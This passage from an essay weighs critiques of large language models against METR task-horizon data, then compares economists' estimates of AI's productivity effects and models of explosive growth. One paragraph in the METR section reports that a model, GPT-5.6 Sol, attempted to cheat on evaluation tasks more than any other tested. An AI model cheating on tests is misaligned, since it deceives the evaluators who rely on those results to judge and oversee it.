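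LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to take this work further, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle that offered a proof in favor of JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. The public evidence for LeCun's approach therefore comes mostly from university work and his years at Meta, and no published JEPA comes close to an LLM in breadth.

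The dispute is harder to settle because "world model" is loosely defined. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, complains that the term can stand for every shortcoming of existing AI. Under a broad definition, the written rules that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing ARC-AGI-3 games already count as a world model.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also argued that LLMs are doomed by the way they write. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a mistake can throw off everything that follows. If each step fails independently with probability *e*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

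(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Setting this to one half gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*).

| Error rate per step | Steps until success falls to half | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 37% |
| 0.01 percent | 6,931 | 90% |

The same table also supports a more optimistic view. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point.

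The formula is weak because it assumes that errors occur independently and that every error is fatal. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its rate of lasting errors is then 0.1 percent, so it can take about 693 steps, instead of 69, before the chance of a lasting error reaches 50 percent. A coding agent makes this kind of repair when a test fails and it fixes the bug. Many tokens also don't matter much, since an odd adjective usually doesn't ruin a sentence.

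Errors can also make further errors more likely, which is worse than if errors were independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a few words per turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but the models' accuracy per step still fell as it went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes, and this happened with larger models too. But models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

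Errors also compound in JEPA. To look ten moves ahead, a planner feeds its own predictions back into the predictor, so small errors grow. The planner limits this by observing the world again after each action or two. An LLM agent also gets new information every time it runs a program or opens a file, so the argument about compounding errors is strongest against a model that writes a long answer without checking anything.

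### What METR's time horizons add

Real tasks offer a better test than running totals. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's "50 percent time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually work several times faster than people.

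If the error rate per hour of human work were constant, the 80 percent horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. The table compares that prediction with METR's figures, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if errors were independent | Actual 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
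| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The actual 80 percent horizons are all shorter than the formula predicts. Success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, so agents fail more short tasks and finish more long ones than expected. The estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours), and METR assumes a particular curve shape to fit them.

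More direct evidence from METR suggests that whether an agent finishes a task depends heavily on whether the task contains something it can't do, and less on an accumulation of bad luck. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, all six would turn out the same way only 3 percent of the time. This helps someone choosing tasks for an agent, provided they can tell in advance which ones it will fail.

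The newest models exceed the range of the original test, whose results METR considers unreliable above 16 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of attempted cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

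Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although most of the human times in the new set are estimates. A model with LeCun's 1 percent error rate and no way to recover from errors could not finish tasks that long.

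Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it.

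The gap is wider still in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent horizons on real research tasks. Faisal puts them at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and Naam calculates that projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. An 80 percent threshold can exaggerate the problem, because nobody could meet it at any task length if one real task in five were impossible or hopelessly vague. The same agents look much better at a lower standard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual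 tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

METR suggests that one reason for the gap is that its tasks come with everything a person needs to know, so they resemble work for a new hire or a freelancer. Most professionals rely on what they have learned over months or years on the same project, and Sutton argues that language models lack this ability to learn from experience.

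### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and general methods that made better use of growing computing power had overtaken those programs. In chess the winning method was massive search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play. Many people who build LLMs took the essay as an argument for scaling, since an LLM uses enormous computing power and very few hand-written rules.

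Sutton disagrees, because an LLM's training text is itself human knowledge and the supply is limited. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, predicted that AI would soon learn mainly from the results of its own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Another is a health assistant that follows a user for months and is rewarded based on measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep, without a person rating its advice.

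Sutton was blunter in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in the title that Sutton "thinks LLMs are a dead end". Sutton argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. He added that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

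Patel replied that imitating people could be a good starting point for learning from experience. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had started with human games, which seems to support Sutton. But a Go program can easily play millions of games against itself, while nobody has a simulator in which an untrained program could learn law by starting with random actions.

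The evidence since then favors a mixture of learning from human text and learning from experience. The models that settled open mathematics problems in 2026 were first trained to predict human text, which makes it hard to defend calling LLMs a "dead end". They also learned from rewards for correct answers, much as Silver and Sutton recommended, so it's no longer true that their training involves no goal. Sutton's remaining objection is that this learning stops when the developer releases the model, whereas an animal such as a squirrel keeps learning.

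### Learning on the job

Patel shares that part of the worry. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes were. Patel thought people work with LLMs in much the same way, and that this limited the models' economic value more than any lack of raw intelligence did. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

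One solution is to keep adjusting the weights during use, but new learning can destroy old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network computes *y* = *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂, and both weights are 0.5. In task A, the inputs (1, 1) should give 1, and they do. In task B, the inputs (1, 0) should give 0, but they give 0.5. Training on task B lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* unchanged because the second input is 0. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped to 0.5. Weights of *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them.

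Developers therefore mix old examples with new ones and retrain in large batches, which is one reason improvements arrive as new models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning erased less of a model's earlier ability than training on sample answers, even when both methods taught the new task equally well.

Updating a model's weights during use already works in narrow cases. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training an open OpenAI model while it worked on a single problem. The model improved on the best known bound for a mathematics problem posed by Paul Erdős and wrote some code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. But the method needed a score for every attempt, and it was designed to find one excellent solution rather than to produce a model that could apply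 what it had learned to the next problem.

Robots have made similar progress. The company Physical Intelligence had a robot practice tasks such as making espresso, with corrections from people, and then retrained it on the results. In *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company reported that this more than doubled the robot's successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks. The robot's network started from a model trained on images and text, so it too learned from both people's data and its own experience. But the company retrained it in batches, so the robot did not learn from each attempt as it happened.

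Developers also have practical reasons not to let a model keep learning from its customers. It might reveal one company's secrets to another, and developers would have to repeat their safety tests as its weights changed. Giving each customer a separate copy would prevent such leaks but add to the cost.

### Memory as a substitute

Agents can instead keep notes, which the harness saves and later puts back into the prompt without changing the weights. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models build a "playbook" of strategies from their own successes and failures, which raised scores on agent tasks by about 10 percentage points. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 results also improved greatly once the harness stopped deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

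Notes have some advantages over new weights. People can read, correct or delete them, and an agent can pass them on to a thousand copies of itself at once. They work well for facts, such as which client insists on paper invoices. Skills are harder to write down, as Patel's saxophone example shows, though an LLM is much better at reading instructions than a music student and can pick up some skills from examples in its prompt. As the notes grow, the agent also has to find the right one when it needs it. A good test would compare an agent that has six months of notes on a job with a new copy of the same model. If the difference were as large as between an experienced employee and a new hire, the employer would hardly care that the weights hadn't changed.

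### How much practice does it take?

A system that learns on the job also has to learn quickly, because few employers can provide a million examples to learn from. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a large model trains on roughly 200,000 times as many.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, made poor generalization the center of his own criticism in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do, which would explain why a model that excels on tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring the first one back. He compared the models to a student of competitive programming who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours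 and does nearly as well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

A common reply is that hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and walking, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This suggests that there is a better learning method, which researchers might still discover.

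### Pearl's objection and what agents can find out

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causation, argues that some knowledge can't come from passively observed data, however much there is. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie describe a ladder with three rungs: seeing what goes together, knowing what would happen if you did something, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different.

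A barometer illustrates the difference between the first two rungs. Suppose there is a storm on 20 percent of days, and the needle is low on exactly those days. Then P(storm | needle low) = 100 percent. But if you push the needle down, the chance of a storm is still 20 percent, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(needle low)) = 20 percent. Someone with only a record of needle readings and storms could not tell whether the needle causes the weather.

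LLMs can answer this question correctly because people have written a great deal about barometers. Pearl replies that the models are summarizing causal knowledge that people worked out. This is a fair description of much of what they know, but it doesn't prevent them from working out more. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system trained only on records of other agents' experiments could then run its own to find cause and effect in new situations.

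Agents now do this routinely. When a program crashes, an agent can change one line, rerun the program and see whether the crash goes away, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Pearl's objection therefore applies much less to a model that can act than to one that only reads. But experiments are quick in software and slow or impossible in many other fields. An agent can't raise interest rates in half of a country to see what happens, and economists who want to know have to rely on assumptions about cause and effect, as Pearl says they must.

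## Daron Acemoglu's small estimate and a larger one from the same formula

Economists often estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by adding up what experiments have found for single tasks, because nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy. Two papers from 2024 did this with the same formula and got answers that differ by a factor of about ten. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the total gain in TFP at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put it at 6.8 percent. Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion, both Nobel laureates in economics, disagree about which numbers belong in the formula, though both did the arithmetic correctly.

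### Adding up tasks

In a task-based model, an economy produces output by completing many tasks, each of which can be done by people or by capital (machines and software). Running a clinic, for example, involves booking appointments, examining patients and billing insurers. AI can raise productivity by taking over a task, helping a person with part of it, improving on a machine that already does it, or making new tasks possible. Acemoglu's estimate includes only the first two.

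To get from tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

TFP gain = share of output affected × average cost saving.

Suppose billing accounts for 5 percent of a country's production costs, and new software cuts the cost of billing by 20 percent. The country saves 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent of its costs, so it can produce about 1 percent more with the same people and machines.

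The theorem is exact only for very small changes. When billing gets cheaper, clinics may send more detailed bills, and some clerks may move to other work. If the economy was already using its resources about as well as it could, small adjustments like these add almost nothing and can be left out of the formula, but large ones can matter.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

The first number is the share of output that comes from exposed tasks. Acemoglu based it on a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each AI could do. The ratings allowed for software that developers might later build around language models. Acemoglu dropped every task rated at half or less and weighted occupations by their total wages. This gave 19.9 percent, which he rounds to 20.

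Using AI doesn't pay for every exposed task. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably use computer vision for 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu had no similar estimate for other kinds of AI, so he applied the 23 percent to all of them. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of output.

The third number is how much labor AI saves on these tasks, and it comes from two experiments. In one, white-collar workers finished short writing tasks, such as press releases, 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. In the other, an AI assistant made customer service workers 14 percent faster on average, although the best fifth of them did not improve. Acemoglu averages the two results to get 27 percent. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 55.8 percent faster, because the assignment was unusually well defined and the AI had trained on a lot of similar code.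 Including it would raise his final result to about 0.9 percent.

Finally, tasks also require offices and equipment, which these experiments did not make cheaper. Labor accounts for about 53.5 percent of the cost, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent. Multiplying all four numbers gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft used 57 percent for labor's share, which gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent, a figure people still often quote. He estimates that GDP would rise a little more than TFP because firms would also invest more. The increase would be 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years, or up to 1.56 percent if investment responds as it did to earlier automation.

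Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that the 0.71 percent, which is easy to misread as an annual figure, is a total for ten years. The blog considered an annual gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's estimate and very close to Aghion and Bunel's.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. AI has to learn hard tasks, which depend on context and have no clear measure of success, mostly by copying what people do. He estimates that at most 73 percent of the exposed work is easy, and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. The gain then falls to

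0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53 percent.

The distinction between easy and hard tasks fits METR's finding that the models of 2026 are much weaker at tasks that need judgment. The "quarter" is a guess, as Acemoglu says, but it hardly affects the result and matters far less than the other inputs. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be 0.49 percent, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the total would be 0.66 percent.

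### Aghion and Bunel's numbers

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column of this table shows Acemoglu's ten-year result if he adopts only that one number from Aghion and Bunel.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
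| Share of output in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of those for which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.84%** | |
| **TFP gain per year, in percentage points** | **0.07** | **0.68** | |

The exposed share makes the biggest difference. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, which assessed the abilities each occupation requires instead of its tasks. A job can rely heavily on abilities that AI shares, such as understanding written text, even if AI can't do most of the work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study doesn't measure a share of GDP but assume that the two shares are similar. A second study that rated individual tasks, by Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues, found 18.5 percent in rich countries, close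 to Acemoglu's figure. For AI as it was in 2023, 20 percent therefore seems better supported than 60.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about the share of tasks for which AI is profitable. The 23 percent figure is based on the assumption that AI never gets cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year, which would leave it at about 8 percent of its starting level after ten years. At that rate, the profitable share would reach around 50 percent in the computer vision study's own projections. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips don't lower the cost of using AI by the same proportion, since other costs remain. Even so, the cost of using AI should still fall, though more slowly.

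Combining the 50 percent with a large saving is a problem, however, because using AI saves almost nothing on a task for which it has only just become worthwhile. The AI costs nearly as much as the worker did. Cheaper AI increases the savings on tasks that were already profitable, but that doesn't justify applying the average saving from the early experiments to every newly profitable task.

The 40 percent labor saving is an average of all three experiments, including the one with programmers. For customer service, it uses the roughly 25 percent gain that workers reached after a few months with the assistant, rather than the lower average. The later figure makes sense for a ten-year forecast because people will have had time to learn the tools. Aghion and Bunel kept the 57 percent for labor's share from Acemoglu's draft, so this difference does not reflect a disagreement.

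With their figures for profitability and labor saving and Acemoglu's for the other two, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.535 = 2.1 percent over ten years, or about 0.2 points a year. This is three times Acemoglu's estimate but less than a third of theirs. Most of the remaining gap comes from different estimates of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

Using the lowest and highest values they found for each input, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add anywhere from 0.07 to 1.24 points to annual TFP growth. They also compared AI with earlier technologies, a method that doesn't depend on tasks. Annual labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If capital's share of income is one third, their task-based estimate of 0.68 points of TFP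 growth corresponds to about 1 point of labor productivity growth, which falls between the two.

The historical comparison assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The gains from electricity also took a long time to appear, so the timing of any gains from AI is uncertain. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large companies' control of data and computing power could also hold the gains back.

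### Other estimates

Most of the other well-known forecasts, including the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, lie between these two or somewhat above them. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts a peak boost of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year and a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. Apollo's chart is a rough guide, since it gives Aghion and Bunel's annual gain as 0.2 to 0.4 points instead of 0.68.

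Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year refers to labor productivity. Converted to TFP growth as above, it is about 1 point a year, or roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's 0.07. The bank's ten-year period also starts later than Acemoglu's, once adoption is widespread.

### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's calculation largely assumes AI stays as capable as it was when researchers measured the inputs. Participants in the writing experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the programmers used a tool based on GPT-3. The exposure ratings allowed for better software but still assumed language models much like those of 2023. An experiment on 20-to-30-minute writing tasks can't measure what today's agents save on day-long programming jobs.

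The formula also leaves out new tasks. Acemoglu agrees that these could raise productivity more than automation does, but he warns that some would be harmful, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

The other big omission is faster research, which Acemoglu left out because large scientific advances from AI did not seem likely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that he dismissed in a single sentence what is probably AI's largest potential effect. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make his judgment about AI's scientific abilities look too cautious, although a proof doesn't raise output until somebody finds a use for it. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say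 their figure may therefore be too low.

This omission affects how long growth stays high, as well as how fast it is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare labor-saving inventions to the light bulb. Productivity grows faster while people are switching to electric light, then returns to its old growth rate at a permanently higher level. They say technologies that keep leading to further inventions raise growth for longer. Both 2024 papers calculate the first kind of effect, in which the faster growth ends once the technology has been adopted.

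The formula is an approximation, but its error is small compared with the tenfold disagreement about the inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths for AI up to 2030. In the most extreme one, multiplying the inputs together gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent over six years, according to MIT Stone Center, while the full model gives 13.4 percent.

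Acemoglu's exposed share also limits how large his result can be. If firms used AI for every exposed task and it eliminated their labor cost, the formula would give 0.20 × 1 × 1 × 0.535 = 10.7 percent, or about 1 point a year. Getting explosive growth from this calculation requires assuming that AI can do far more of the economy's work or adding something the formula omits.

### Updating one number

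As an illustration, we can replace only the labor saving with a more recent figure and keep Acemoglu's other inputs. The "substantial change" scenario of Korinek and colleagues assumes that AI raises productivity by 56.8 percent each time someone uses it for a task. Work that cost $100 would then cost about $64, a saving of 36 percent. This is an assumption from a 2026 scenario, not a measurement. The calculation becomes

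0.20 × 0.23 × 0.36 × 0.535 = 0.0089, or 0.89 percent over ten years.

Even a saving of 100 percent would raise the estimate to only 2.5 percent, because the first two inputs limit AI to 4.6 percent of output. Better models could therefore have a large effect on the estimate only by increasing the number of tasks AI can do or making its use profitable in more places.

The assumed speed matters too. The "modest change" scenario uses inputs very close to Acemoglu's and gives almost the same total gain, 0.7 percent, but over six years instead of ten. It therefore adds 0.12 points a year instead of 0.07.

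### Has Acemoglu changed his estimate?

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. His paper appeared in print in *Economic Policy* in 2025. The online calculator, which the center updated in November 2026, still lists his original inputs. Digital Today reports that he told MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that his view had not changed much in two years, because studies had not yet shown a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs.

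The following month, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55 percent over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. That estimate comes from the 2024 draft, where it was the hard-task figure, and the published paper lowered it to 0.53 percent.

Acemoglu set out his reasons in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) presents in Chinese. He expects AI to fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years, because it is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs. He gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but from which consumers gained little for two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

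The number is about the same as in 2024, but it now seems to cover a narrower set of tasks. The original 4.6 percent included both tasks where AI helps a worker and tasks it takes over, while the essay's figure includes only work that AI replaces completely. Someone could accept the newer claim and still expect a much larger productivity gain from AI that assists people.

The data so far don't contradict Acemoglu. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on American productivity still appeared small and that most firms used it little or not at all. But Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity would also predict this for the early years.

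In the essay, Acemoglu claims that AI's achievements in programming are confined to laboratory conditions. That is harder to defend, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies are unusually well placed to use AI, so their experience may not apply to a hospital or a law firm. But it does show that the obstacles vary, which a single figure of 23 percent for all exposed tasks cannot reflect.

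Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that automation produces big gains only when machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people. He sees more promise in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before, such as a tool that helps teachers predict where their students will struggle. He doubts that the industry is heading that way, and in MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers* he calls it "a losing proposition" to market AI agents as replacements for people. If companies did build tools like the one for teachers, updating the formula's four inputs would not fully capture the benefit, because the formula counts only savings on work that people already do.

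## Models that predict explosive growth, and the economists who doubt them

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth because it counts only one round of savings on existing work. In other models, higher output pays for more machines or more research, which raises output again. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that this feedback will cause double-digit growth soon. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule it out, and that an undergraduate textbook model can produce explosive growth from ordinary-looking numbers. The dispute is mostly about which assumptions fit the real economy.

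### Machines that make more machines

In most growth models, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. If capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by 2^(1/3) − 1, or 26 percent. If machines could do all the work, including building and repairing other machines, doubling them would double output.

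How fast such an economy grows depends on how quickly the machines multiply:

growth in capital = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the United States invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Each dollar of capital then produces 40 cents of output a year. With the same figures, a fully automated economy's capital would grow at an ordinary rate of 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03).

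If better technology doubled the yearly output of each dollar of machinery to 80 cents, capital would grow by 11 percent a year. Another doubling would raise that to 27 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that replace people and keep getting better or cheaper, unless society invests a far larger share of its output.

### AI that produces ideas

Better machines come from ideas, which everyone can use at once without using them up. Jones and Tonetti describe research with an idea production function:

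new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ.

Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research, and q is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra research helps, and φ shows whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. Dividing both sides by Q gives

growth rate of ideas = q × R / Q³.

When the stock of ideas doubles, Q³ becomes eight times as large, so keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. The supply of human research depends on how many people a country can train and pay, but if AI can do the research, the supply depends on computing power, which a richer economy can buy more of.

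Growth accelerates if each doubling of ideas makes the economy rich enough to pay for more than eight times as much research. Suppose it pays for ten times as much. Ideas then grow 10/8 = 1.25 times as fast, so if one doubling takes ten years, the next takes 8, the one after that 6.4, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years, which is why some models predict infinite income by a particular date. No real economy could reach infinite income, but one could grow extremely fast before something stopped it. If each doubling paid for only five times as much research, growth would slow down.

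In general, if doubling the stock of ideas multiplies output by 2ʳ, growth accelerates when λ × *r* is greater than 1 − φ. Growth can therefore explode even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research grows quickly enough to compensate.

### Forecasts from these models

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built scenarios in which AI gradually learns to do harder tasks. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit and how soon AI reaches it. According to AI Frontiers, growth in their scenarios reaches 18 percent a year. The magazine calls this 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but the extra growth per year is more than 200 times what he estimated.

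*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates how much a society invests in AI, how it divides computing power between training and running AI, and how much work AI automates as a result. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of them. These results surprised Epoch AI, which had expected explosive growth to require something closer to full automation.

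In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth. They found that growth models often predict it by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, but they put the odds of it happening this century at only about even.

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, doubts that we can learn much from the models about growth this fast. In AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, he points out that a decade of 20 percent growth would produce roughly 90 years' worth of ordinary progress. Economists leave out of their models details that haven't mattered at 2 percent growth, such as how long it takes to get a building permit, but those details might matter a great deal at 20 percent.

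### Why a few slow tasks can hold everything back

The main economic argument against an explosion is that production has weak links. A restaurant with a robot that cooks instantly still can't serve more meals than its waiters can carry. Economists express this idea with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (Σ wᵢ × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, wᵢ is the weight of that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, doing more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

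With σ = 0.5 and two equally weighted tasks, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.5/y₁ + 0.5/y₂).

At the start, both tasks are at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82. If AI makes that task free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Making half of all work free therefore at most doubles output, as long as the amount of other work stays the same. Doubling output over 15 years requires growth of about 4.7 percent a year.

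The last condition matters a lot. If everyone who did the first task moved to the second and worked just as well there, y₂ would also double and output would quadruple, which means growth of 9.7 percent a year over 15 years. The real gain would probably fall in between, because a laid-off accountant would need time to become a good electrician.

The same arithmetic shows how growth could be very fast long before AI can do every task. If AI made 30 percent of tasks free and the workers moved to the rest, output would roughly double. If that took four years, the economy would grow by almost 20 percent a year. This illustration leaves out the details of GATE, but it shows that weak links limit the total gain, not how quickly it arrives. Growth would slow again after four years unless AI took over more tasks.

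### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change what people spend money on. In the two-task example, each task starts with half of all spending. After the first becomes ten times as productive, its price falls so far that the second takes 91 percent of spending. Another tenfold improvement in the first task would then raise output by only 9 percent.

Health care, education and government take up a growing share of the economy because their productivity improves slowly, while manufactured goods take up a shrinking share because they keep getting cheaper to make. The fastest-improving industries therefore count for less and less in overall growth. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol.

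Jones and Tonetti note that a computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If AI followed the same pattern, it could become very powerful and still account for a small part of the economy. The comparison is weaker for an AI that could also do the tasks still left to humans, because no computer has been able to do that.

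### What happens in Jones and Tonetti's simulations

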